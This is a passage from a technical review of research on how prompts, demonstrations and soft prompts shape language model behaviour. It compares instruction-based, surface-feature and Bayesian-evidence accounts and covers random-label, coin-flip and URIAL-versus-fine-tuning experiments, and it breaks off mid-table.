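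People usually gave the natural language inference answer even when the template contained an irrelevant remark. With a complaint about the inflections of Middle English, they did so 79% of the time, compared with 67% to 83% for four instruction-tuned models. Given two sentences and a yes-or-no question with no clear task, people apparently tend to check whether one sentence follows from the other. So a model that ignores the remark and does the same isn't showing a failure to understand instructions.

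Misleading templates gave a different result. The researchers chose sentence pairs for which the task stated in the template and the inference task have opposite answers. In one pair, the premise explains that male rabbits are bucks and females are does, and the hypothesis is that a female rabbit is a buck. The sentences share many words, so the answer is "yes" if the template asks about word overlap, but "no" if it asks whether the hypothesis follows. People mostly did the task the template stated. When it asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, their answers never matched the inference task, while those of T0++ and GPT-4 always did. That comparison used only five sentence pairs. Across all the misleading templates, GPT-4 came closer to the human pattern than the other models, although its results varied a lot.

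This rules out the irrelevant templates as evidence for the surface account but leaves the misleading ones. Even those are hard to interpret for frozen GPT-3, because its sixteen demonstrations answered a different question from the one in the template. Of thirty examples that Webson and Pavlick labelled by hand, seventeen were implications and only one was a paraphrase, so a "yes" would rarely make sense if the template asked about paraphrase. A person who saw sixteen such answers might reasonably decide that the question was a mistake.

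In newer instruction-tuned models, the tendency to do the usual task seems to depend heavily on size. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong answer to reading questions. On questions that a model had answered correctly under normal instructions, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still picked the correct answer 95.72% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so 4.15% of the time. Failures also mostly fell with size when the task was to give the opposite sentiment or double the answer to a sum, although the largest model did worse than the 9-billion-parameter one on one arithmetic dataset. Neither this study nor the comparison with people included base models, so base models may need instruction tuning to override a familiar task in this way.

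### Demonstrations with random labels

Demonstrations allow a more direct test on frozen base models, because an experimenter can corrupt one part and leave the rest unchanged. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models sixteen demonstrations of a task but drew the labels at random, so a positive review might be labeled "negative". They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Five were base models, including GPT-3, and the sixth had extra training on demonstrations.

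For nearly all models, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In a task with two labels, about half of the random ones are correct by chance, but the team also tested demonstrations in which every label was wrong. The base model GPT-J then lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did significantly better than with no demonstrations. On multiple choice, it kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations.

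Other corruptions hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with random sentences from a news corpus lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the usual method, in which the model predicts the label from the input. The drop was at most 2 points when the researchers instead picked the label that made the input most probable, which doesn't require the model to produce the label. Giving only the inputs or only the labels worked about as badly as giving no demonstrations, or worse.

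These results are the strongest support for the surface account in frozen base models. A prefix could apparently produce most of its effect by showing the model what kind of input to expect, which words can be answers, and how inputs and answers alternate. Min and colleagues infer that the model learned during pretraining to associate positive reviews with the word "positive", and that demonstrations help it use this association. They suspect that instructions work the same way.

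The inference has limits that they partly acknowledge. Their averages obscure cases such as GPT-J on financial news, where random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points. They also tested only tasks with a fixed set of options. Mismatched examples seem to be much more harmful in tasks that require writing text, based on an experiment with GPT-3 described below.

### Larger models and the labels

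Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the random-label experiment with LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models and came to a different conclusion. They measured the probability a model assigned to the correct label, as well as how often that label was the most probable. With random labels, the largest LLaMA-2 model did worse on all nine tasks. For film reviews, its average log-likelihood fell by 0.51, so the geometric mean probability of the correct label fell to about 60% of its former value ($e^{-0.51} \approx 0.60$). Accuracy can stay the same despite such a fall if the correct label remains the more probable one.

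They give four reasons why the earlier study might have missed this:

- It measured only scores based on the top answer.
- It mostly used sixteen demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows with more.
- Only one of its models had over 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more strongly.
- On some tasks its models may have been close to guessing even with correct labels, and then there is little to lose.

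Kossen and colleagues also asked models to identify which of two team members had written a private message, a task no model could know from pretraining. After seeing labelled messages, LLaMA-2 models did significantly better than guessing. They must have used the pairing between messages and labels, because the layout and the two possible labels alone could not produce that result.

Reversing the labels makes the test harder. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models demonstrations with reversed labels but scored their answers against the true ones, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score well below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance, while that of base PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell clearly below chance. Large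 models also lost little accuracy when "foo" and "bar" replaced the usual labels, which suggests that they can learn an arbitrary pairing when the labels' usual meanings don't conflict with it.

Smaller recent models sit in between. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found that eight demonstrations with reversed labels cut the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews from 92.5% to 47.4%. The labels clearly mattered, but the model didn't consistently reverse its answers. (The paper's headline result, an "override rate" of exactly zero, is true by definition, since it counts predictions that match both the true label and its opposite.)

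A model can fail to reverse labels for reasons other than shallow processing. It has to set aside the usual meaning of "positive", and in Krishna Kumar's experiment the prefix also contained an instruction to classify the sentiment of the review. A model that kept using "positive" for favourable reviews was following that instruction. A model that does reverse the labels must still distinguish favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. These experiments are therefore evidence against a version of the surface account in which only the layout and the list of labels matter, at least for large models. They don't show that a model follows instructions, because learning a pairing from examples is a different ability.

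### A fixed prefix for unrelated tasks

In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2023) use a prefix of eight demonstrations, each from a different task and each containing an instruction, an input and an output. They put this same prefix before the instruction and input of every new task, and none of the eight tasks appears in the evaluation.

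The team built the prefix only from demonstrations of classification tasks whose instructions list the possible answers. One demonstration asks whether the speaker in a dialogue is the "agent" or the "customer" and gives the answer "agent". No two demonstrations share answer choices. On 119 new tasks, the prefix improved every base model the team tried. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, scored higher with the prefix than GPT-3 did without it, though GPT-3 is about thirty times larger.

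To find out which parts of the demonstrations matter, Ye and colleagues replaced the inputs, outputs or instructions and ran base GPT-3 on twelve of the tasks. They always kept the new task's instruction intact. Scores combine exact matches for short answers with word overlap for longer ones.

| Prefix | Average score | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.66 | 0% |
| Complete | 44.24 | 100% |
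| Random sentences as inputs | 44.27 | 100% |
| Random words as outputs | 38.30 | 59% |
| Random sentences as instructions | 31.18 | 10% |
| Random instructions, with the answer choices put back | 38.92 | 64% |

The inputs made no difference, so the model was not learning to solve the demonstrated tasks. With a random input, nothing in the demonstration explains why the answer is "agent" rather than "customer", but the output is still one of the words that the instruction lists. Random instructions broke this link between instruction and output and removed nearly all the benefit. Adding back one sentence with the answer choices restored the link and recovered 7.74 points. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model probably picks up a simple correspondence, close to string matching, between the instruction and the output.

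Their other results also show some plain copying. When all the demonstrations had the same answer choices, GPT-3 tended to give very short outputs or repeat one of the labels from the prefix, and its average score on text-writing tasks fell from 58.77 to 52.32.

But string matching can't explain the whole table. Random outputs break the match as thoroughly as random instructions do, because a random English word is almost never one of the listed choices. If only the match mattered, both corruptions should lower the score by about the same amount, but random outputs lower it by 5.94 points and random instructions by 13.06. Even with the answer choices put back, the score is 5.32 points below that of the complete prefix, so something else in the instructions was useful. Random news sentences change the style of the text as well as its content, so the useful part might be the instructions' meaning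 or only that they look like instructions. Replacing each instruction with a real one from another task, while keeping the correct answer choices, would help separate the two.

String matching also has trouble explaining the results on new tasks. Choosing a word from the instruction narrows the options but does not identify the right one. On classification tasks, the complete prefix averaged only 33.86, about what guessing among three listed choices would give, so this rule might account for much of the performance there. It helps much less with writing a headline or turning data into sentences, yet adding more classification tasks to the prefix also raised scores on such writing tasks. When the team instead paired outputs from the new task itself with random inputs, scores on writing tasks fell to 24.98, less than half the fixed prefix's score.

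Ye and colleagues suggest that the prefix makes the model rely more on whatever instruction comes next. They looked for this in the attention weights of OPT-6.7B, another base model, on 500 items from five writing tasks that copying the input can't solve. For the first token of the output, $o$, they compared the average attention to the instruction tokens $I$ with the average attention to the input tokens $X$:

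$$\text{InstAttn} = \frac{\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{t \in I} a_{lh}(o,t)}{\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{l,h}\sum_{t \in X} a_{lh}(o,t)},$$

where $a_{lh}(o,t)$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $t$. The prefix raised this ratio from 0.6172 to 0.6758. The change is in the direction they predicted, but it is small, and they call the analysis preliminary. More attention to the instruction would also help a model that only searches it for answer choices. To show that the extra attention improves the answers, someone would have to block it and measure how much of the prefix's benefit disappears.

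## The view that a prefix is evidence about which text is being continued

According to the evidence account, a prefix works by changing what kind of document the model is probably continuing. Someone who finds a torn page that begins "Preheat the oven" can guess roughly what came next without being asked for a recipe. Similarly, a base model can predict a web page better if it uses the first few sentences to infer whether the page is a recipe, an exam or a court judgment.

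Both the meaning and the layout of a prefix can be evidence about which text is being continued, so this view is consistent with most of the findings described so far. That breadth is appealing but also risky, because an account that fits every result explains very little. The view is easiest to test when the experimenter knows all the possible sources of the text, so much of the evidence comes from experiments with coin flips.

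### Weighing possible sources

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a GPT-3 prompt which says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". The most probable next word is "Polish". Short biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The first two statements are evidence that the prompt comes from this kind of text, in which a nationality follows the name.

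Write $\tau$ for a source, meaning a process that generates a certain kind of text, and $s$ for the prefix. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\tau \mid s) \propto P(s \mid \tau)\,P(\tau).$$

The prior $P(\tau)$ is the probability of the source before any text appears, roughly its share of the pretraining documents. The likelihood $P(s \mid \tau)$ is the probability that this source would produce exactly this prefix. The posterior $P(\tau \mid s)$ is the probability of the source given the prefix. The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to": one computes the product for every source, then divides by the total so that the results sum to one. The prediction for a continuation $x$ is an average over sources,

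$$P(x \mid s) = \sum_{\tau} P(x \mid s, \tau)\,P(\tau \mid s).$$

In the invented tiramisu example, a prefix containing a cook's letter raised the odds of getting a recipe rather than more requests by a factor of 84. If recipes came only from cookery columns and more requests came only from lists of requests, that factor would mean the prefix is 84 times as probable in a cookery column as in a list of requests.

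Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the model for this to happen. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why training pushes a model towards it. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of a text when the sources are mixed according to the prior, and $p_\theta(x)$ the probability that the model assigns. The model's average extra loss, compared with a predictor that knows the mixture, is

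$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}[-\log P(x)] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,p_\theta) \ge 0.$$

A model with none of this extra loss would predict exactly as if it weighed the sources, whatever it did internally. Real models only approximate this, and how closely they do so has to be measured.

A prefix made of separate examples is strange text, since a real biography of Einstein wouldn't jump to Gandhi after one line. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference can still succeed. The tokens inside each example favour the right source, while each jump between examples can favour a wrong one by a limited amount. If the right source gains more from each example than it can lose at each jump, its posterior probability approaches one as examples accumulate. The proof assumes that the pretraining text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that move between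 unobserved states and emit tokens), that the model has learned this mixture exactly, and that the right source is in it.

They also trained small models on 1,000 artificial documents from five such sources. Accuracy improved with more examples in the prefix and with longer examples. Adding examples did not help when the training documents all came from a single source, or when the prefix came from a source outside the training set. These results fit the theory well, but the effect of order fits less well. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10–40%, although they carry nearly the same information about the source in any order.

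A post from the Stanford AI Lab connects this theory with the random-label experiments of Min and colleagues. A wrong label on a film review is evidence against the source in which labels match reviews, but the review, the label words "positive" and "negative", and the layout are all evidence for it, so that source can still be the most probable. The theory also explains why random labels should harm performance somewhat, as Kossen and colleagues found, and why the harm should grow with the number of demonstrations.

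### A coin of unknown bias

Genewein and colleagues use coin flips because every quantity in Bayes' rule is then easy to compute. Each sequence comes from a new coin, the source $\tau$ is the coin's probability of heads, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally probable beforehand. A prefix with $h$ heads and $t$ tails has likelihood $\tau^h(1-\tau)^t$. Averaging over the posterior gives the probability that the next flip is heads:

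$$P(\text{heads} \mid s) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

With no prefix, the predicted probability of heads is one half. Three tails in a row lower it to $1/5 = 0.2$, and eight flips with one head also give $2/10 = 0.2$, but later flips change the prediction less after the longer prefix. If three heads follow, the prediction rises to $4/8 = 0.5$ after the short prefix and only to $5/13 \approx 0.38$ after the longer one. To make a predictor behave like a 0.2 coin through a long sequence, a prefix has to rule out other coins, which takes many flips.

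Trained transformers can closely match Bayesian prediction. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer on flips of coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8 and another on flips of coins with any bias, then tested both on new sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. The model trained on only two biases had the better prior for this test, and its total log loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower. Exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits.

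### Targets that a prefix cannot reach

Suppose we want the predictor to behave as though someone had picked one of two coins with equal probability, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with a 0.8 chance, and then kept flipping that coin. The table compares this target with the predictions of the formula above when every flip so far has landed heads.

| Heads seen after the prefix | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
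|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: even mixture of the two coins | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Uniform prior, no prefix | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Uniform prior, prefix of five heads and five tails | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

With a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads $\tau$, the posterior after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is proportional to $\tau^h(1-\tau)^t$, which has a single peak at the share of heads in the prefix. The target has two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and nothing in between, so no sequence of flips can produce it, however long. A balanced prefix gives the right probability for the first flip after it but makes later predictions worse, because it puts the peak at 0.5, which the target excludes. Adding more balanced flips only makes that peak sharper. An unbalanced prefix favours one of the two coins over the other.

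Genewein and colleagues describe exceptions to the coin result. If the predictor were trained only on 0.2 and 0.8 coins, a balanced prefix would leave both equally probable. One can also construct an artificial set of sources in which the prefix is a program that specifies the mixture, so that every mixture is available. Language models may be closer to this last case than to the coins, since people write instructions like "pick one of the two coins, then flip it ten times" and follow them with the results. The coin result therefore doesn't rule out getting a mixture from a language model with a written prefix.

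The other limit is that no prefix can raise the probability of a source that had no share in pretraining, because $P(\tau) = 0$ makes the product in Bayes' rule zero. Genewein and colleagues apply this only to sources that need substantially different behaviour. A bias of exactly 0.2137 may never have come up in training, but nearby biases did, and they lead to almost the same predictions. A device that strictly alternates heads and tails does need substantially different behaviour, and the coin predictor goes on predicting close to 0.5 however many alternations it sees.

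A longer prefix doesn't help when none of the training sources fits it. Feder and Urbanke measured such a case. They trained transformers on sequences in which each token stood for a pair of symbols that changed independently of each other. For the test they shuffled the token labels, which destroyed the independence. They calculated from the training sources alone that an ideal predictor would keep losing 2.237 bits per token more than one that knew the test source, however long the sequence became. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits per token.

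These limits come from the pretraining data and are separate from those of the transformer's architecture. The novelty limit is hard to locate for a large language model because nobody has a list of the sources. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some unseen sources by recombining familiar parts, such as a known subject with a known operation like copying or reordering.

### Prefixes against weight changes

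Genewein and colleagues tested the theory on a small transformer and on an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time. They trained both on flips from coins of every bias, then tried to adapt them either to a single coin of bias 0.2 or to an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8. They tried all 64 hard prefixes of six flips, optimised soft prompts made of six vectors of 128 numbers each, and tuned the weights in several ways.

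On the single coin, the soft prompt made both networks' predictions as good as those of a predictor that knows the bias. The best hard prefix did worse, as the formula implies it must, because six flips are too few. The predicted probability of heads is 0.125 after six flips with no heads and 0.25 after six with one head, and later flips easily change either prediction. Six trained vectors can move the activations further than six flips can, because they aren't restricted to the two values a flip can have. In the transformer, the resulting activations looked unlike those that real flips produce, but the predictions stayed good for 200 flips, even though the tuning had used sequences of only 50.

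No kind of prefix reached the optimum on the mixture. The soft prompt came closest, but lengthening it from six vectors to 25 helped very little. Tuning all the weights did reach the optimum, as did LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the transformer's weight matrices. This is good evidence for the Bayesian account, because it had predicted which of two similar-looking targets a prefix could reach. However, the theory covers only prefixes made of real flips, so it did not guarantee that soft prompts would fail too.

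A further experiment doesn't fit this view. Genewein and colleagues optimised soft prompts for transformers with random, untrained weights. The prompted networks predicted flips almost optimally for coins of every bias and came fairly close on the mixture, though both results got much worse beyond 50 flips. An untrained LSTM hardly responded to the prompts. An untrained network has learned no prior to update, so Bayes' rule can't explain why the prompt works. The optimiser must have found useful computations among the random weights. A successful soft prompt is therefore weak evidence that a pretrained model already had the behaviour.

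### Why the best prefix can look wrong

The best prefix for a task can be unrepresentative of the task. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026) searched every possible prefix up to a fixed length. In their simplest case, the predictor was trained only on flips of coins that land heads with probability 0.2 or 0.7. The best prefix for predicting a 0.7 coin is all heads.

This follows from the likelihoods. Each head is $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$ times as probable under the 0.7 coin as under the 0.2 coin, and each tail is $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$ times as probable. Five heads give odds of about 525 to 1 in favour of the 0.7 coin and a predicted probability of 0.699 that the next toss is heads. Three heads and two tails have a share of heads closer to 0.7, but they give odds of only 6 to 1 and a prediction of 0.629. The best prefix is the one that best distinguishes the right source from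 the alternatives, so it depends on what the alternatives are. When all biases were equally probable in training, the best prefix contained about the right share of heads, provided that both the prefix and the sequence to be predicted were long enough.

Demonstrations by an expert can also be inefficient. Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on records of a game with two slot machines, played by agents whose skill ranged from random choice to near-optimal. Each prefix showed eight moves and their payouts, and the predictor then played 300 moves on new machines. It won less after prefixes from the expert agent than after the best prefixes, in which the player hardly explored and kept choosing the machine that paid. Expert demonstrations had to be about four times as long to work equally well.

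The team also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma-3 models on film reviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote candidate prefixes, and the team measured how well each one helped the models predict positive or negative reviews. For GPT-2, "Already forgetting about it." was among the best prefixes for both kinds of review. For Gemma-3, the best prefixes mostly matched the reviews' sentiment, with "Recommended." for positive ones and "Hooey." for negative ones. With 250 reviews, the search seldom found the best prefix, and it needed around 1,700 to find it half the time. Some odd prefixes that win prompt searches may therefore have won by chance because the test set was small.

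Wenliang and colleagues remark that an optimal prompt might look like gibberish to a person. Their coin results allow for this in principle, because under Bayes' rule a prefix's value depends on how well it separates sources, not on whether people can read it. But every candidate in the film-review test was ordinary English, so that experiment can't show that gibberish would work better.

### From coins to language models

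Nobody knows the sources or the prior for real text, and someone free to choose both can make Bayes' rule fit almost any behaviour. At the extreme, they could treat the language model itself as the only source. The proof by Xie and colleagues doesn't solve this problem because, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, it doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

One way to test the account is to give language models coin flips in words. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) did this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, using several base models and their instruction-tuned versions. All of them favoured heads before seeing any flips. This isn't necessarily an error in a predictor of text, since people may write "heads" more often than "tails". More surprisingly, when a sentence stated how often the coin lands on heads, the base models mostly gave heads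 a probability of 60% to 80%, whatever the stated number. This is a problem for the instruction account. It is also a problem for the evidence account, because such a sentence should be excellent evidence about what the writer reports next.

Example flips did change the predictions. As few as three clearly changed those of Llama-3.1-8B, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's bias. Gupta and colleagues then showed models 50 flips with 75% heads followed by 50 flips with 25% heads. A modified Bayes' rule fit the predictions best. It multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor $\gamma$ at each new flip. For a coin that never changes, $\gamma$ should be 1. The fitted value was 0.88 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.33 for OLMoE, another base model. All past flips together therefore count for at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ flips, or about eight for Llama and one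 and a half for OLMoE.

Gupta and colleagues call this local Bayesian updating with a slight discount, a description that suits Llama better than OLMoE. Some forgetting makes sense when the coin changes halfway through, but one or two remembered flips aren't enough to distinguish a 0.75 coin from a fair one. With so short a memory, the effect of a longer prefix would also last no longer than that of a short one, contrary to one of the theory's basic predictions. *BayesBench* (2026) compared language models' predictions with the $(h+1)/(h+t+2)$ formula over 100 flips. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but those of smaller models often stayed too close to one half, and those of larger models frequently became too extreme.

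Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a test that doesn't require knowing the prior. If a model has seen 50 coin flips, its prediction for flip 51 should equal its average prediction for flip 80 after it generates the flips in between, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. This is called the martingale property, and any Bayesian predictor that treats the order of the flips as irrelevant has it.

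Most of the models passed with 25 invented flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common with 100. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

Falck and colleagues' result rules out exact Bayesian inference about data whose order doesn't matter, but not the broader evidence account. A predictor can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and still fail their test if some of the sources it considers have trends or repeating patterns, as many real documents do. Falck and colleagues also acknowledge that small errors accumulate when a model continues from its own output. Still, anyone who appeals to these other sources should say what they are and what else would follow from them. The coin experiments suggest that language models use a prefix as evidence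 but weigh it quite badly, at least when the evidence is a list of random events.

Instructions are harder for the theory to explain. Wenliang and colleagues say that a request such as "Give me a sequence of 70% ones." lies outside it. A request could be treated as evidence of a document in which somebody answers it, but the document's source must then supply a suitable answer to a request it has never produced before. That requires the general mapping which, on the instruction account, is in the weights. In terms of the earlier split of an answer's probability, evidence about the source explains why a prefix raises $p(R \mid x)$, the probability that the model answers at all. Which answer it gives, governed by $p(y \mid x, R)$, needs a further explanation, which the instruction account offers for new requests.

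### What each account predicts

The table applies each account in its simple form, for a base model that knows the languages involved.

| Change | Instruction account | Surface account | Evidence account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The effect stays, because the meaning does. | The effect changes if the layout, the answer words or strings to copy change. | The effect stays if the same sources would plausibly use the new wording, and weakens if the wording suits other sources. |
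| Translation | The effect stays. | Most of the effect disappears, apart from what layout and shared tokens produce. | The task mostly stays, but documents in the new language become more probable, so the output may change language or style. |
| Scrambled prefix | The effect fades as the meaning becomes harder to recover. | The effect stays if it depends on particular words, and disappears if it depends on layout or word order. | The effect weakens. The words still indicate a topic, but the disorder points to corrupted or low-quality text. |
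| Unreadable prompt found by search | It should not work, unless the model finds a meaning that people miss. | It can work if its tokens trigger the right features. | It can work if its tokens are much more probable under the right source than under the others. |
| Task absent from pretraining | A clear instruction can work if it combines familiar demands. | It fails, unless copying or matching strings is enough. | It fails, unless known sources, or familiar parts of them, already produce the behaviour. |

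## How close written prefixes come to fine-tuning

The size of the effect that the three accounts have to explain depends heavily on the test. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the URIAL prefix made two base models perform about as well as their instruction-tuned versions. In later studies with newer base models and other tests, URIAL usually did worse than tuning.

### URIAL on newer models

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared base models prompted with URIAL to the tuned versions from the same developers. GPT-4 graded their answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up.

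| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, tuned | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher than fine-tuning only on the first turn, and only with Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, two models that Lin and colleagues had already tested. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter base model with URIAL gained 0.10 points on the first turn, while the tuned version gained 1.59. A prefix written for Llama 3 might have done better, since Zhao and colleagues found that examples chosen for one base model didn't reliably help others.

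URIAL's weakness on the second turn comes partly from its three examples, which are all single exchanges. Extending each example to two turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, closing nearly half the gap with the tuned model. The same change raised Mistral-7B-v0.2's score by only 0.13 points.

### Decoding settings

URIAL's success came partly from how Lin and colleagues picked tokens. They always took the most probable token (a temperature of 0) and applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn with no prefix and 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse under some other settings, while the tuned model did about equally well under all of them. So tuning partly serves to make answers reliable under ordinary random sampling, and a base model that rambles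 when sampled may still have a decent answer as its most probable continuation.

The prefix still has a meaningful effect. Zhao and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4-Turbo. With the same decoding settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 won 2.9% of comparisons without demonstrations and 12.0% with one.

### Layout, description and examples

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, split URIAL into its layout (the headings that mark queries and answers), its system text (the description of the assistant) and its examples. They tested every combination of these parts on three sizes of Llama 2, with 100 ordinary and 100 unsafe requests. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5.

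| Parts included | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Layout | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| System text | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Layout and system text | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Examples | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

The examples mattered most. Every 7B configuration that included them beat every 70B configuration that didn't, and adding the other parts to them changed the average very little. Adding the system text to the examples alone did raise the 7B model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00, but it slightly lowered the model's helpfulness.

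The system text, which describes an assistant, also improved the answers of frozen base models without any examples, a kind of case that Webson and Pavlick's study of GPT-3 lacked. In the 70B model, it worked only with the layout; without it, the model wrote only eight tokens on average. The improvement supports the instruction account, but not decisively, because a paragraph announcing a list of conversations with an AI assistant is also good evidence about what kind of document follows.

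Zhao and colleagues changed the examples and found that Llama-3.1-8B did almost as well with URIAL's three answers alone (6.83) as with the full question-and-answer pairs (6.95). Moving each answer to the wrong question lowered the score to 5.69, below the 6.25 that the model got with no examples. Using answers from unrelated categories lowered it to 3.73. With six examples, moving the answers to the wrong questions lowered the score from 7.81 to 2.13.

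These results differ sharply from those of Min and colleagues, who found that random labels do little harm in classification. The surface account can't explain them if it holds that only layout matters, because misplaced answers leave the layout intact. Answers alone also worked, much as training on responses without instructions was enough in Hewitt and colleagues' response tuning. In both cases the model apparently doesn't need examples of how requests map to answers, but a prefix that shows a wrong mapping can still override what the model learned in pretraining.

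### More demonstrations, or better ones

Zhao and colleagues tested whether adding examples improves on URIAL, now that context windows are longer. They drew the examples from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 synthetic instructions and responses. First-turn scores rose, then levelled off after 10 to 30 examples, and second-turn scores fell.

Searching for good examples worked better on MT-Bench. The team tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated this with fewer candidates for the fifth and sixth. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 6.95 to 7.61 with the first addition and to 7.81 with all three, against 8.27 for the tuned model. But the team selected the examples by their scores on the same MT-Bench questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the best of these prefixes won 8.6% of comparisons, while three random SkillMix examples without URIAL won 11.6%. The search therefore probably fitted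 the prefix partly to MT-Bench.

### The same examples in the prefix or in the weights

Comparing URIAL with a commercial chat model confounds two differences, because tuning changes the weights and also uses far more data. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by comparing a prefix of SkillMix examples with fine-tuning on the same number of examples. On the first turn, the two methods performed almost identically for Mistral-7B-v0.2 up to 50 examples, but fine-tuning kept improving with more. With Llama-3.1-8B, the prefix was better for 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prefix.

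Fine-tuning was clearly better on the second turn, even though SkillMix contains only single exchanges. On the evidence account, fifty separate questions and answers are strong evidence that the document is a list of them, so the model is more likely to predict another separate exchange than a developing conversation. Fine-tuning makes good answers more probable without putting such a list in front of the conversation.

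The team also measured how far each method moved the model's predictions on 25 responses. With URIAL, Mistral's next-token probabilities differed from the base model's mainly for the first few tokens, after which the difference dropped to nearly zero. Fine-tuning on three examples produced a larger change that lasted throughout the response, so methods with similar scores can change the model's predictions in quite different ways.

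Other tasks show a similar pattern. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), prompting with four examples gave 77.7% accuracy, while three kinds of fine-tuning gave 68.1% to 77.3%. With 32 examples, prompting reached 89.6% and fine-tuning 88.6% to 90.5%. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning overtakes prompting at between 10 and 100 examples. It also reports that fine-tuning a model on inputs preceded by demonstrations works at least as well as the better of prompting and fine-tuning alone.

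Some studies nevertheless report that prompting beats fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, attribute this to uneven comparisons, such as fine-tuning for a single pass over the data or giving one method more examples. They gave 18 models up to 1,024 strings from artificial languages, such as strings of digits that obey a hidden grammar. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to slightly altered, invalid ones. Fine-tuning mostly won on the language the model had been shown, and the two methods tied on related languages. Larger models did better with prompting but not with fine-tuning. These grammars can't have been in the pretraining data, so a prefix had no existing skill to bring out, and it makes sense that fine-tuning had the advantage on the language it was trained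 on.

### What three examples leave out

Huang and colleagues also tested Llama 2 on IFEval, a set of 541 requests with rules that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase. They compared the standard URIAL prefix with the official chat models and with models they fine-tuned on LIMA or the much larger Alpaca dataset (56,000 examples).

| Test | No prefix | URIAL | LIMA | Alpaca | Official chat model |
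|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 7B | 26.5% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 27.4% | 41.5% |
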